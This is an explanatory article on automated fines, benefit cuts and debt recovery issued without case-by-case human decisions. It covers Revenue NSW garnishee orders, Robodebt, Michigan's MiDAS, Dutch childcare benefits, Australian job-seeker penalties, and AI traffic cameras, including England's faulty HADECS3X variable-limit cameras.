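# Automated fines, benefit cuts and debt recovery issued without case-by-case human decisions

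## How a record becomes a penalty without an official deciding

An automated sanction is a fine, a benefit cut or a debt that a computer system imposes without an official judging the individual case. Speeding fines from roadside cameras are the most familiar comparison, though in some countries an official looks at each photograph first. Governments have used the same approach to reclaim welfare payments, accuse unemployed people of fraud, and stop payments to job seekers who miss an appointment. Typically, software compares one record with another, applies a rule that officials wrote in advance and prints a letter. Little of this involves artificial intelligence in the current sense.

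Every penalty requires a determination, the formal finding that a person broke a rule or owes money. An official or a judge used to make that finding one person at a time, which took time and money, but they could notice that the address was wrong or that the person had been in hospital. Software can issue thousands of determinations in a night, applying the same rule to everyone whether the rule is sound or faulty.

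### The chain of steps

The systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly this order:

1. Someone makes a record, or a device does. A camera photographs a number plate, an employer reports a year's wages, a caseworker notes a missed appointment.
2. Software infers a breach from the record.
3. The agency, or its software, issues a determination.
4. A notice goes out to the person.
5. If no reply comes by the deadline, the agency treats the silence as acceptance.
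6. The agency collects, by withholding a benefit or by taking money from wages or a bank account.
7. An official reviews the case if the person asks.

Unlike a court, an automated system imposes the penalty before any hearing. A hearing takes place only if the person penalised asks for one, and that person may never have opened the letter about it.

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes, fines and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales, ran a nearly complete version of this chain from early 2016. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the process in a statement of facts that the agency accepted as accurate. A person first got a penalty notice and then a reminder. If the fine stayed unpaid, the file went electronically to Revenue NSW, where software checked that it contained a name, a date of birth, an address and offence details in the right format. The software did not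 check whether the person had committed the offence. It then generated an enforcement order, compared the address with the road authority's records, and sent the order with a 28-day deadline. On day 37 it asked the road authority to act against the person's driving licence or vehicle registration. Those restrictions took effect 14 days after a further letter. If the debt was still unpaid, a rule engine determined the next step.

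The agency preferred to use garnishee orders, which compel a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. Every night it sent Australia's four largest banks a file listing thousands of people. The banks' systems, which were almost entirely automatic, searched for accounts in those names and transferred the money. The agency gave debtors no specific notice before or after an order. Some found out when they could not pay for their groceries, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), a later investigation of the same system. Staff stepped in only when the software hit a problem, such as a fine it could not confidently match to an existing customer. A debtor could incur 170 Australian dollars in enforcement fees before any staff member looked at the case.

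The process continued only if the person did not pay, agree to a payment plan or contact the agency to dispute the fine. At least three notices went out before any money left an account, which was a real safeguard for anyone who received them. Many of the people who complained to the NSW Ombudsman did not dispute the fine itself, but objected that the order had taken their money for food or the bus home. The New South Wales case is therefore better evidence of how much harm such a process can cause than of how often it penalises the wrong person.

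Review was the last stage, and it was limited. The state's Fines Act gave no right of appeal against a garnishee order itself. A person could ask the agency to withdraw or annul the earlier enforcement order, go to court, or request a refund for hardship, though the debt remained after a refund. In the financial year 2018–19 the agency issued more than 1.6 million garnishee orders against about 237,500 people, and about 557 people asked for a refund. The number of requests is weak evidence of whether people were satisfied, because many orders found no account or no money, and the people who lost money got no notice explaining what had happened.

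Historically, only a court could make a garnishee order, after considering the size of the debt and the debtor's circumstances. From 1998 the state agency could issue its own. Staff did this by hand, and the annual number of orders was 6,905 as recently as 2010–11. Electronic transmission to the banks began around 2013, and from 2016 the software issued the orders itself. The NSW Ombudsman reviewed the parliamentary debate on the law that let the agency issue orders and found no mention of them in the minister's speech or the discussion that followed. Legislators had concentrated on licence suspensions and the seizure of property.

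### Where the official stands

From 2016 to March 2019, the New South Wales system sent out an order once its rules selected a person, without an official deciding each case. The unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan ran its fraud detection in a similar way, using a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that MiDAS determined both whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The agency did not say until the autumn of 2015 that employees would start double-checking the findings.

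Under bulk approval, the system decides and an official signs off a whole batch. Revenue NSW adopted this method in March 2019, after the ombudsman questioned whether its orders were legal. Each day a member of staff received a summary report with red and green lights for eleven criteria that everyone on the list had to meet and sixteen that would exclude a person, such as being dead, bankrupt or in custody. If the lights were green, the official approved the file. On 23 March 2020 one such report covered 7,386 people. The rule engine had already applied the same criteria to draw up the list, so a red light could appear only if there was a coding error or if the report and the engine used inconsistent rules. The official was in effect confirming that the program had run as written, and could not tell from the lights whether any particular person ought to lose the money.

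A system can also only select the people whom officials then examine. The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model, a statistical model that scores applications, to choose which childcare benefit applications officials would check. Strictly, this is not an automated sanction, because an official still makes the determination, but the selection can have serious consequences. According to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), an estimated 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds under an anti-fraud policy built on that algorithm.

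Real schemes mix these arrangements, so it is often more useful to examine each step than to classify the whole system. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how, before a cancellation, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the computer then cancelled the payment automatically, without anyone judging whether cancellation was the right response.

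Suspensions under the same framework involve even less deliberation. For job seekers in its strictest phase, a recorded failure stops the payment at once and the explanation comes afterwards. An employee of a private employment company often records the failure. In 2023–24 these companies issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 later received a financial penalty, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

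### Three ideas that recur

Data matching means comparing records held by two bodies to find discrepancies. Suppose a council compares its list of residents' parking permits with the national vehicle register and finds a permit for a car registered to somebody else. The match shows that the two records differ, but not why. The resident may be letting a friend park for free, the resident may have sold the car last week, or a clerk may have mistyped the plate.

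Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, depended on this technique. Its online system, launched in July 2016, compared the earnings on a person's benefit record with what employers had reported to the tax office, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Compliance officers had previously done parts of this work by hand.

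In auto-adjudication, the system also makes the determination itself, by rule, instead of passing the case to an official. A public library does this when its computer adds a late fee at midnight without a librarian deciding that the book is overdue. This is sensible for library books, since the due date and the return scan are nearly all there is to know. It works less well for fraud, which usually depends on what the person knew and intended, because a discrepancy between two databases doesn't show either.

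Under a reversed burden of proof, the accused person must disprove the breach or debt, instead of the agency having to prove it. A tenant is in the same position when a landlord keeps part of the deposit for a scratched table and will return it only if the tenant produces a photograph from the day they moved in. Without a photograph, the tenant pays for the scratch even if someone else made it.

In Robodebt, the missing evidence was a payslip. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might need wage records five or six years old. If the person did not respond, or left gaps, the system filled them with a fortnightly figure derived from tax data, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. This was income averaging, which divides a yearly income evenly over fortnights and treats the result as what the person earned in each one. A Senate inquiry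 used "Reversal of onus of proof" as a heading in its report (Parliament of Australia, 2017). The burden shifted more crudely in Michigan, where people challenged their fraud findings and lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the findings, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

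### The five systems side by side

The Robodebt dates below come from *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the summary of a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The Michigan and Netherlands dates come from Carr and Bouwmeester. The Michigan dates cover the period of the wrongful fraud findings.

| System | Country | Years | What went in | What came out | Where a person was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
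| Traffic cameras | Many | In use for decades | A measured speed or a photograph, and the vehicle register | A fine, usually addressed to the vehicle's registered owner or keeper | Inferring the breach, and in some countries the determination as well |
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2019 | Income data from the tax office and earnings on the benefit record | A debt to the government | The determination, when the person did not reply or left gaps |
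| MiDAS | United States (Michigan) | 2013–2015 | Records on benefit claimants and employers | A fraud finding, loss of benefits and a demand for money | The determination |
| Childcare benefits | Netherlands | 2012–2018 | Benefit applications, with a risk score for each | A list of people to check, then repayment demands and fines of up to 100% | Choosing whom to check |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Australia | From 2018, with a pause on some cancellations from July 2024 | A record of a missed task or appointment | Suspension, reduction or cancellation of payments | Suspension before any review, and the step from a recorded failure to cancellation |

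Only the Dutch case centred on a learned model, which scores people using patterns in past data. The others ran on fixed rules. The technology lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", and Bouwmeester calls its method of flagging people a simple algorithm. The rule engine in New South Wales contained more than 130 business rules and no machine learning. In September 2018, that state added a learned model to estimate how likely a debtor was to be vulnerable, for example through homelessness or mental illness. The agency spared anyone who scored 35% or more.

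Whether a system uses a learned model or a fixed rule affects where to look for the fault. Even the builders of a learned model may struggle to say why it picked one person over another. Anyone with the agency's permission can read a fixed rule. In New South Wales, specialists drafted the rules and a senior executive had to approve each change. Officials therefore made general decisions in advance, without seeing the individual person's file.

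### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason is volume, which would be hard to handle by hand. Unpaid fines in New South Wales ran at about 400 million Australian dollars a year in 2016, and Revenue NSW told the ombudsman that its priority was to "reduce the incidence of debt". Bank orders suited that aim because they were, according to the agreed statement of facts, "very cheap to administer". The agency did not need to know where a debtor banked. It could send an order to one bank after another until one found an account, which is why the 1.6 million orders of 2018–19 averaged nearly seven per person.

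Money was a major concern elsewhere too. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion US dollars in 2010, after the recession, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, Carr writes. The official goals for MiDAS were to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, improve customer service and data accuracy, and reduce operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The Australian government presented Robodebt as a way to make welfare more sustainable and repair the Budget, according to the Senate inquiry's *Introduction and background* (Parliament of Australia).

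Agencies also argue, with some merit, that automation is fairer, because a rule engine should treat identical cases the same way even when an official's mood might lead to different decisions. Revenue NSW said that its engine selected people consistently, under rules approved beforehand, and that separate programs could no longer pick the same debtor for several enforcement actions at once, as they had before. The minister who introduced the state's fines law in 1996 also promised "equity of treatment", by which he meant that nobody should escape a fine by ignoring it.

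Treating every file the same way can still affect people unequally. The NSW Ombudsman points out that fines already fall hardest on people with low incomes, and that a garnishee order, which takes money from a bank account, can do more harm than the older remedy of seizing property. Seizure usually takes durable goods that a household can live without, while a garnishee order can take money needed for groceries. Seizing property also requires someone to deal with each debtor individually.

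## Traffic cameras: from a measured speed to a fine in the post

Speed cameras start with better evidence than the other systems compared here. A speeding offence consists of little more than a vehicle, a place, a limit and a speed, and a camera can capture nearly all of that. It often can't show who was driving, and it can hardly ever show why they were speeding. Much of the procedure after the photograph exists to find the driver, and far less attention goes to the reason for the speed.

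Britain is a good example because its government publishes the technical rules in detail. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) sets them out for England, Scotland and Wales.

### Measuring the speed

A radar camera sends a microwave beam across the road at a known angle. The waves that bounce off a moving car come back at a slightly different frequency, an effect known as the Doppler shift, and a faster car produces a bigger shift:

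shift = 2 × speed × beam frequency × cos(angle) ÷ speed of light

British devices transmit at about 24.1 gigahertz, according to the Home Office's *Frequently asked questions* (2024), a companion to the handbook. A car driving straight towards the radar at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, shifts the frequency by about 2,150 hertz. When the beam crosses the road at an angle, the shift is smaller, and the device corrects for it. If the installer gets the angle wrong, every reading from that camera will be wrong in the same direction.

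An automatic camera also has to check each speed by a second, independent method. Two photographs taken a known time apart are enough, because they show how far the car moved. The system must reject the offence if the second result differs from the first by more than 10%. If the radar reads 40 mph, for example, the speed from the photographs must be between 36 and 44 mph.

Average-speed cameras measure a car's speed over a stretch of road rather than at a single point. One camera records when the car enters the stretch, another records when it leaves, and a computer divides the distance by the time. Suppose the cameras stand two miles apart on a road with a 50 mph limit. A driver who keeps exactly to the limit takes 144 seconds. A car that takes 120 seconds, or one-thirtieth of an hour, has averaged 2 ÷ (1/30) = 60 mph.

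The calculated speed is only accurate if the distance between the cameras is right. Surveyors measure it three times along the inside of the bends and use the shortest result, so the computer slightly understates the speed of anyone who took a wider line. Without human involvement, the computer finds pairs of identical number plates, calculates a speed from satellite time and repeats the calculation with a separate clock. If the speed is below the enforcement threshold, it automatically instructs the cameras to delete their records.

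The permitted errors also favour the driver. At speeds up to 66 mph, an average-speed system may read no more than 2 mph too high, and above that no more than 3% too high. At speeds up to 50 mph, it may read as much as 5 mph too low, and above that as much as 10% too low.

### Approving the camera instead of judging the case

British law uses type approval so that courts need not examine every reading afresh. Type approval is the official certification that a model of camera may produce evidence of an offence. A court can accept the record from an approved automatic camera without corroborating evidence.

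To get approval, a manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to test production models. The standard test involves 500 speed measurements, a number the Home Office takes from an international recommendation. Under that recommendation, no measurement may be more than 3 km/h too high, or more than 3% too high at speeds above 100 km/h. After approval, the manufacturer can't change any part of the device, including its software, without permission. A qualified technician should also calibrate each camera once a year, using equipment whose accuracy is traceable to national standards.

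Five hundred test readings without an error are good evidence against a common fault, but weaker evidence against a rare one. A device that misread one car in 200 at random would still pass about 8% of the time, which is a good reason to check every reading by a second method as well.

Type approval and calibration replace separate judgements about each measurement with a single judgement about the device. This is reasonable for speed, since a radar that measures one car correctly will probably measure the next one correctly too. But approval covers only the instrument and its software, so it doesn't help establish whether the plate belonged to that car or who was driving.

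### The tolerance

British police don't usually act as soon as a driver exceeds the limit. Hatton's *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, gives thresholds that forces can follow, but chief constables can set their own.

| Speed limit | Device tolerance | Action usually starts at | Awareness course possible up to | Court from |
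|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 32 mph | 35 mph | 42 mph | 50 mph |
| 50 mph | 52 mph | 57 mph | 64 mph | 76 mph |
| 70 mph | 73 mph | 79 mph | 86 mph | 96 mph |

Enforcement starts at the speed limit plus 10% plus 2 mph. Drivers who qualify may take a speed awareness course instead of a fine, provided they haven't taken one in the previous three years. Otherwise they get a fixed penalty and three penalty points, or a court summons at higher speeds. Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers know they are unlikely to be penalised for driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone.

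A small cut in the speed tolerance can greatly increase the number of offenders, even if nobody drives faster. RAC's *Tougher speeding rules could lead to thousands more drivers being caught* cites a projection of more than 347,000 prosecutions in six months after London's Metropolitan Police lowered its threshold, up 259% on the six months before the change.

### From a number plate to a name

Software then finds the number plate in the image, cuts it out and converts the characters into text. Which?, a British consumer organisation, cites an estimate of about 97% accuracy from Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner. At that rate, the country's cameras would make more than two million misreads a day. Most of these probably do no harm, because most passing vehicles have broken no rule. In an average-speed system, a misread at one end usually means that the computer finds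 no matching pair, so the driver escapes a fine.

A correct reading can also lead to the wrong person. Between March and October 2025, a driver named Eric Lytra received nine parking charges after someone copied his registration by using black tape to turn an L into an E. The software had read the plate correctly. Another driver, James Aitchison, dropped his partner at a station on two consecutive days. The cameras missed him leaving on the first day or arriving on the second, and the operator inferred that he had stayed overnight. He had to disprove this with train tickets and location data from his phone. Both cases involved private parking firms, but a public authority that relies on plate reading faces the same problem.

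For a speeding offence, the police look up the plate in the national vehicle register and write to the registered keeper. They normally have to send this notice within 14 days of the offence, and the keeper has 28 days to reply. Devon and Cornwall Police (2026) issued 237,157 notices from fixed cameras in 2025–26, or about 1,050 for each of its 226 sites.

The notice requires the keeper to say who was driving. A keeper who doesn't respond may end up before a magistrates' court on a more serious charge, with six penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000, according to Cumbria Police. The ordinary fixed penalty carries three points. In New South Wales, a keeper who doesn't respond has enforcement fees added to the fine.

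Keeper liability makes the registered owner or keeper responsible for a camera-detected offence unless that person names another driver. Without it, a photograph of the back of a car would often be useless because it doesn't show the driver. South Australia sends registered owners the fines for using a mobile phone while driving, and its police sent 46,476 in the first six months of enforcement. Keeper liability is convenient for the police and tolerable for most families, who can usually work out who was driving. It is harder on an owner who can't remember who had the car, or whose plate someone has copied.

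Seatbelt cameras can lead to drivers being fined for their passengers' behaviour. In New South Wales, a driver whose passenger wears a belt incorrectly faces a fine of 423 Australian dollars. About 88% of the camera fines in the first year were for belts worn incorrectly, and nearly two-thirds of those went to drivers because of their passengers, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reported that the motoring organisation NRMA wants drivers to be able to nominate an adult passenger to pay instead.

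Whether a penalty is criminal or civil affects whether the authority has to identify the driver. Speeding in Britain is a criminal offence that puts points on a licence, and enough points lead to a driving ban, so the police need to know who was driving. With civil penalties, which include British councils' parking penalties and many US camera tickets, the vehicle's owner owes the money whoever was driving, and nobody gets points. A mistaken civil penalty does less damage because it can't lead to anyone losing their licence. But the authority also doesn't need to ask who was driving, and asking is one of the few ways a mistake might be discovered.

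### What the official sees

In Britain, an operator must verify every record from an unattended camera before it can leave the police viewing system. The operator sees the vehicle, the reading and the surroundings, and the Home Office designed the system so that an officer can consider extenuating circumstances before deciding whether to prosecute. A British speeding fine is therefore not an automated sanction on the strict definition. The check is more substantial than the bulk approval at Revenue NSW.

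A photograph rarely shows extenuating circumstances. An officer at the roadside can hear the driver's explanation and give a warning, or can send someone to court for driving slightly over the limit outside a school at home time. Hatton acknowledges that cameras "do not account for any mitigating factors" and that this can make enforcement seem unfair. A driver rushing a sick child to hospital has to explain this afterwards, in reply to the notice.

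### Cameras that judge what a driver is doing

Speed can be measured, but telling whether a driver is holding a phone or a wallet requires interpreting a photograph. Phone-detection cameras use machine learning to help with this, unlike most of the welfare systems. New South Wales began a trial of these cameras in December 2019 and brought them into full operation in March 2020, according to NRMA. Several cameras and an infrared flash photograph each passing vehicle. Software discards the images that show no offence, usually within an hour, and staff examine the rest.

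The authorities have since extended the method to seatbelts. The New South Wales cameras checked 140 million vehicles in the first year of seatbelt fines. Software that wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 innocent vehicles would have flagged nearly 14,000 of them that year.

Queensland has published the fullest account of how a photograph becomes a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the state's software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, sometimes assessing the same vehicle for different offences. The software ruled out 98.7%. People working for the camera supplier reviewed the remaining 2.7 million, and the state's revenue office checked the cases they had not ruled out before issuing any fines. The process led to about 114,000 fines, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical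 checks*.

Only about 4% of the assessments that reached a person therefore led to a fine. This low rate is partly deliberate. The supplier reviews many images so that people can check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. A filter like this is meant to flag many innocent drivers, on the assumption that a person will check the results. The auditors thought the human review was a useful control, but criticised the transport department for never having carried out a full ethical risk assessment.

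In New South Wales, staff reject a much smaller share of the software's flags. *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* reports that software flagged 85,328 possible seatbelt offences and the state issued 72,104 fines, so about 16% of the flags did not lead to fines after human review. The article says these figures cover the first year, but Xinhua gives 126,728 camera-detected seatbelt fines for 2024–25, so the periods probably differ. The rejection rate is more useful here than the totals. New South Wales hasn't published an equivalent rate for its phone cameras.

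In 2026 the state's transport agency proposed issuing penalty notices based on the software's examination of the image, without a human check, according to WhichCar. The proposal had not yet gone to the state government for discussion. If New South Wales had fined everyone its software flagged in the seatbelt figures above, it would have issued about 13,200 more fines, nearly all of them presumably wrong or unprovable. The agency could reduce that number by acting only on the clearest images, but more offenders would then escape a fine. This would not work with Queensland's settings, which rely mostly on reviewers to separate the guilty from the innocent.

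Reviewers don't catch everything either, and Western Australia has withdrawn more than 2,000 of about 53,000 camera fines. The state fined 300,000 drivers in 12 months, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). It is still expanding the system, and four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines and licence points on 1 December 2026. The Seatbelt Advocacy Group, a campaign group, called them "robo-debt on wheels", according to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026).

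Camera fines resemble Robodebt in that the recipient has to notice an error and contest it. But Robodebt relied on averaged earnings, while a camera fine is based on a picture of the event itself. New South Wales lets drivers see that picture online, so a driver fined for holding a phone can use it as evidence if it clearly shows a sandwich.

Other places are trying similar cameras with varying amounts of human checking:

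- In South Australia, an adjudicator reviews every image of a suspected phone offence before a notice goes out, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since July 2026 the notice has cost an adult 700 Australian dollars, including a levy for victims of crime, and three licence points.
- In England, a trial in the West Midlands captured almost 19,000 images of apparent phone and seatbelt offences in two weeks, as the West Midlands Combined Authority's *Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* announced in October 2026. One showed a small child on a passenger's lap without a belt.
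- In Virginia, a law in force since July 2026 lets local governments use cameras against drivers who roll through stop signs or fail to stop at crosswalks. The president of Obvio, which makes the cameras, says that law enforcement must approve each citation, but did not share how this works, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents*. One driver who received several tickets had to write a statement to the company, which removed three of them.

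Bus-lane enforcement needs less interpretation because a car is either in the lane or not. New South Wales uses two cameras to read the number plates of unauthorised vehicles, according to the NSW Government's *View a camera image of your offence*. However, the image may not show that a car had swerved into the lane to let an ambulance through.

### Safety, money and who pays

Governments defend these cameras mainly by pointing to falling offence rates. In South Australia, the new cameras detected about 1,300 drivers a day using phones in June 2024. The figure had fallen to around 350 when fines began on 19 September, and six months later it was 86% below the starting level, according to the Premier of South Australia. Most of the fall therefore came during the grace period, when offenders received at most a warning letter. If that holds elsewhere, a government could get much of the benefit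 before issuing any fines.

Offences have been falling for longer in New South Wales. The state's transport secretary told Shepparton News that its cameras caught as many as one driver in 400 using a phone when enforcement began and one in 1,200 in 2025. The state government also reports a 60% drop in seatbelt offences in the first year of fines.

These declines are large, and at least some of them probably reflect better driving. But the cameras record behaviour only where they are installed, and some drivers may put the phone down for 200 metres and then pick it up again. There is also no comparison group, so the figures don't show what would have happened without cameras.

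Counts of fines are an even poorer guide. In Devon and Cornwall, the annual number of fixed-camera notices rose by 45% in two years while the number of sites barely changed. The force was upgrading cameras during that time, so better equipment may explain the increase. *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* reported that Western Australia's road safety minister, Reece Whitby, had no doubt that cameras had saved lives. He noted that they had detected 114,000 seatbelt offences in an eight-month trial, more than double the number of fines since. But he was comparing detections with fines, and not every detection becomes a fine.

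None of these figures measures crashes or injuries. For seatbelts, a link is at least plausible, since the New South Wales government says that wearing a belt correctly doubles the chance of surviving a crash. *Modelling the Trauma Reductions of Applying Mobile Phone Detection Cameras* (Stephan and Allen, 2021) forecast the possible effect for that state three years before seatbelt fines began, so it does not measure injuries avoided.

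A proper evaluation would compare injuries before and after the cameras were installed, both on roads with cameras and on similar roads without them. The comparison roads matter because authorities often put cameras where there has been a run of crashes. Some of those places were just unlucky, and crashes there would have fallen the next year anyway. Researchers have studied speed cameras for much longer than phone and seatbelt cameras, and have generally found fewer crashes near them, though their estimates vary widely.

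The complaint that cameras exist to raise money has some basis. Phone and seatbelt cameras in New South Wales have brought in more than 400 million Australian dollars in five years, according to a Seven News figure that WhichCar repeats. The NSW Parliament's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Seatbelt Enforcement) Act 2023* (2023) partly addresses the complaint by directing seatbelt-camera fines into a road safety fund, so the treasury can't spend the money on something else. Some incentive remains, because the fund's managers still benefit when more people offend. But a camera that changes behaviour reduces its own revenue, and a government interested only in money probably wouldn't begin with months of warning letters.

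Speed camera fines raise two concerns about poorer people. The first is the size of the fine. A 423-dollar penalty may be most of a week's rent for a cleaner but only an irritation to a surgeon, and the reviewer doesn't know which of them is driving. The second is where the cameras are. If an authority puts more of them in poorer districts, residents there will pay more even if they drive no worse than anyone else. A map of fines can't show whether this is happening, because the number of fines depends on both where the cameras are and how people drive past them. Figures on traffic and speeds are also needed, as are figures on injuries, since people in those districts may also have the most to gain from slower cars. Licence points are harder for a rich driver to ignore than a fine, but a delivery driver can lose their job because of them.

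## When cameras were wrong: fines cancelled in bulk

If a camera has a fault in something the type-approval tests did not cover, every camera of that model can make the same mistake, and the resulting notices look as sound as any others. This happened on England's motorways, where 154 cameras sometimes enforced a speed limit that did not match the signs above the road.

### A limit out of step with the sign

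On the busiest English motorways, the speed limit changes during the day, and electronic signs show the current limit. The cameras there measure each vehicle's speed but get the limit from the sign system.

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, began upgrading its cameras in 2019 to a model called HADECS3X. It announced in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that there was sometimes a slight delay between these cameras and the signs. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, traces the problem to a ten-second grace period after the limit changes, during which a camera should not activate. A car travelling at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in that time.

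The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* in December 2025 that the delay caught drivers in two ways. If the sign changes from 50 to 60 mph and a driver passes at 58, a camera still using the old limit records the driver as 8 mph over it. That is enough for British police to act, although the driver has done nothing wrong. If the sign instead drops from 60 to 50 just as the same driver reaches it, the driver is over the new limit but has had no time to slow down.

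In both cases the camera could have measured the speed perfectly, so neither a second measurement by another method nor an ordinary calibration would have exposed the fault. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists calibration certificates for four cameras of this model, dated between 2021–22 and 2025–26. Technicians were therefore certifying cameras of this type during the years when the errors occurred, though those four may or may not have been faulty.

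Human review did not stop the errors either. A police operator looking at one of these records would have seen a real car and a believable speed. The temporary fix, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*, was to send police forces extra data so they could filter out faulty captures. This suggests that reviewers had previously lacked the information they needed to spot the problem.

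### How rare the error was

National Highways found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million:

2,650 ÷ 6,000,000 ≈ 0.00044, or about 0.04%

That is roughly one activation in 2,260, or an average of about 17 errors for each of the 154 cameras over nearly five years. This error rate is very low compared with those of the welfare systems discussed later.

The police don't pursue every activation, however, so fewer than 2,650 drivers can have received a wrongful penalty from these known errors. The count starts in 2021, but Lightwood told National Highways to extend its search back to 2019, when the upgrade began, so the total could rise.

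The fault affected only drivers who passed a camera around the time the speed limit changed, so their risk was higher than the average. If, for illustration, 1% of the activations came within a few seconds of a change, that would be 60,000 activations, and the 2,650 errors would be more than 4% of them.

Officials said the fault amounted to fewer than two errors a day and involved cameras on only 0.2% of England's roads. In *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, the transport blogger Chris Ames (2026) objects to the second figure, with some reason, because variable-limit motorways are only a small fraction of English roads.

 

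The 154 affected cameras made up more than a third of the roughly 400 cameras on the motorway network, according to Winn Solicitors' *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025). Ames suspects that the fault affected every HADECS3X camera in use.

### From the first warning to a public statement

The fault went unnoticed for years, and National Highways was then slow to act on it:

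- **January 2025:** National Highways first learns of an issue.
- **10 September 2025:** It tells the Department for Transport about an anomaly on the M5 motorway, after a challenge to a speeding offence there.
- **13 October 2025:** Ministers learn that the problem is national.
- **17 October 2025:** National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police.
- **15 December 2025:** National Highways tells the public.
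- **November 2026:** The government publishes an independent review.

The January date comes from the review, which Ames quotes. Lightwood's earlier statement to Parliament described events only from September onwards. If errors continued at their average rate, the cameras made about 400 more between the first warning and the pause in October.

A challenge to a single offence prompted the report to the department. Few other drivers would have had reason to challenge theirs, because a notice can arrive two weeks after the journey, when hardly anyone remembers what an overhead sign displayed at a particular second. Most would assume that they had missed a change in the limit. Even someone who felt sure of the sign might take the awareness course or pay the fine, since contesting it meant disputing an approved camera's evidence in court.

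Ministers also kept the problem from the public for two months after learning it was national. Lightwood said they did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement, and perhaps encourage speeding, before they had a solution. The concern has some merit, because drivers who know the cameras are off may well go faster. The pause in October had also stopped new cases from reaching the police. But people who had already received points or lost their licences did not know during those two months that the evidence against them might be wrong.

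The delay came up in the House of Lords in January 2026. Baroness Pidgeon, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the review would examine how long the roads agency had known, and the minister, Lord Hendy, confirmed that it would, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026).

Tracey Westall, who led the review, found that National Highways had made wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem, made little use of data, and failed to follow its own procedures, including those for managing a crisis. According to Ames, the report identifies ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control between the first warning and the public announcement. Westall concluded that senior leaders did not take ownership of it "as swiftly and decisively" as they should have.

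Westall's independence was limited because she was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which also supplied her staff and received weekly progress updates. The terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), ruled out any finding of liability or blame. They covered National Highways and its dealings with suppliers, but did not list the Home Office's type approval of the cameras as a matter to examine. The criticism she published is more credible because she was so close to the department, but finding out why type approval failed to prevent the fault would require a different inquiry.

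### Why the police dropped sound cases too

The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. As a result, the police cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and discontinued thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions.

Nearly all of these drivers had probably been speeding. If the average error rate applied, only about nine of the 20,000 pending cases would be wrong, so the police let off thousands of guilty drivers along with a few innocent ones.

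Lightwood's statement does not give the police chiefs' reasons, but one may be that speeding is a crime, so the prosecution has to prove it. Once the police knew that some records were wrong, any defendant could ask how the police knew that the record in their case was right. Sorting the cases would have taken time, and a speeding prosecution in England generally has to begin within six months. By mid-December National Highways had given the police data to start contacting affected drivers, so some sorting must have been possible, but cancelling all the cases was still quicker and easier to defend.

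The remedy was narrower for drivers whose cases had already finished. The government promised refunds and the removal of points only to those who had been wrongly penalised, not to everyone these cameras had caught. It took responsibility for finding them, and its official guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, told drivers to do nothing until the police contacted them. This spared drivers from having to prove their innocence, but left anyone the search missed with little guidance on what to do.

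### A second fault and the loss of approval

National Highways announced in December 2025 that it was putting a fix in place, but ten months later it was still not in use. The roads minister, Justin Madders, was asked how many cameras had received the fix and replied that it was "undergoing thorough testing", according to Ames (2026) in *Speed camera go-slow continues*.

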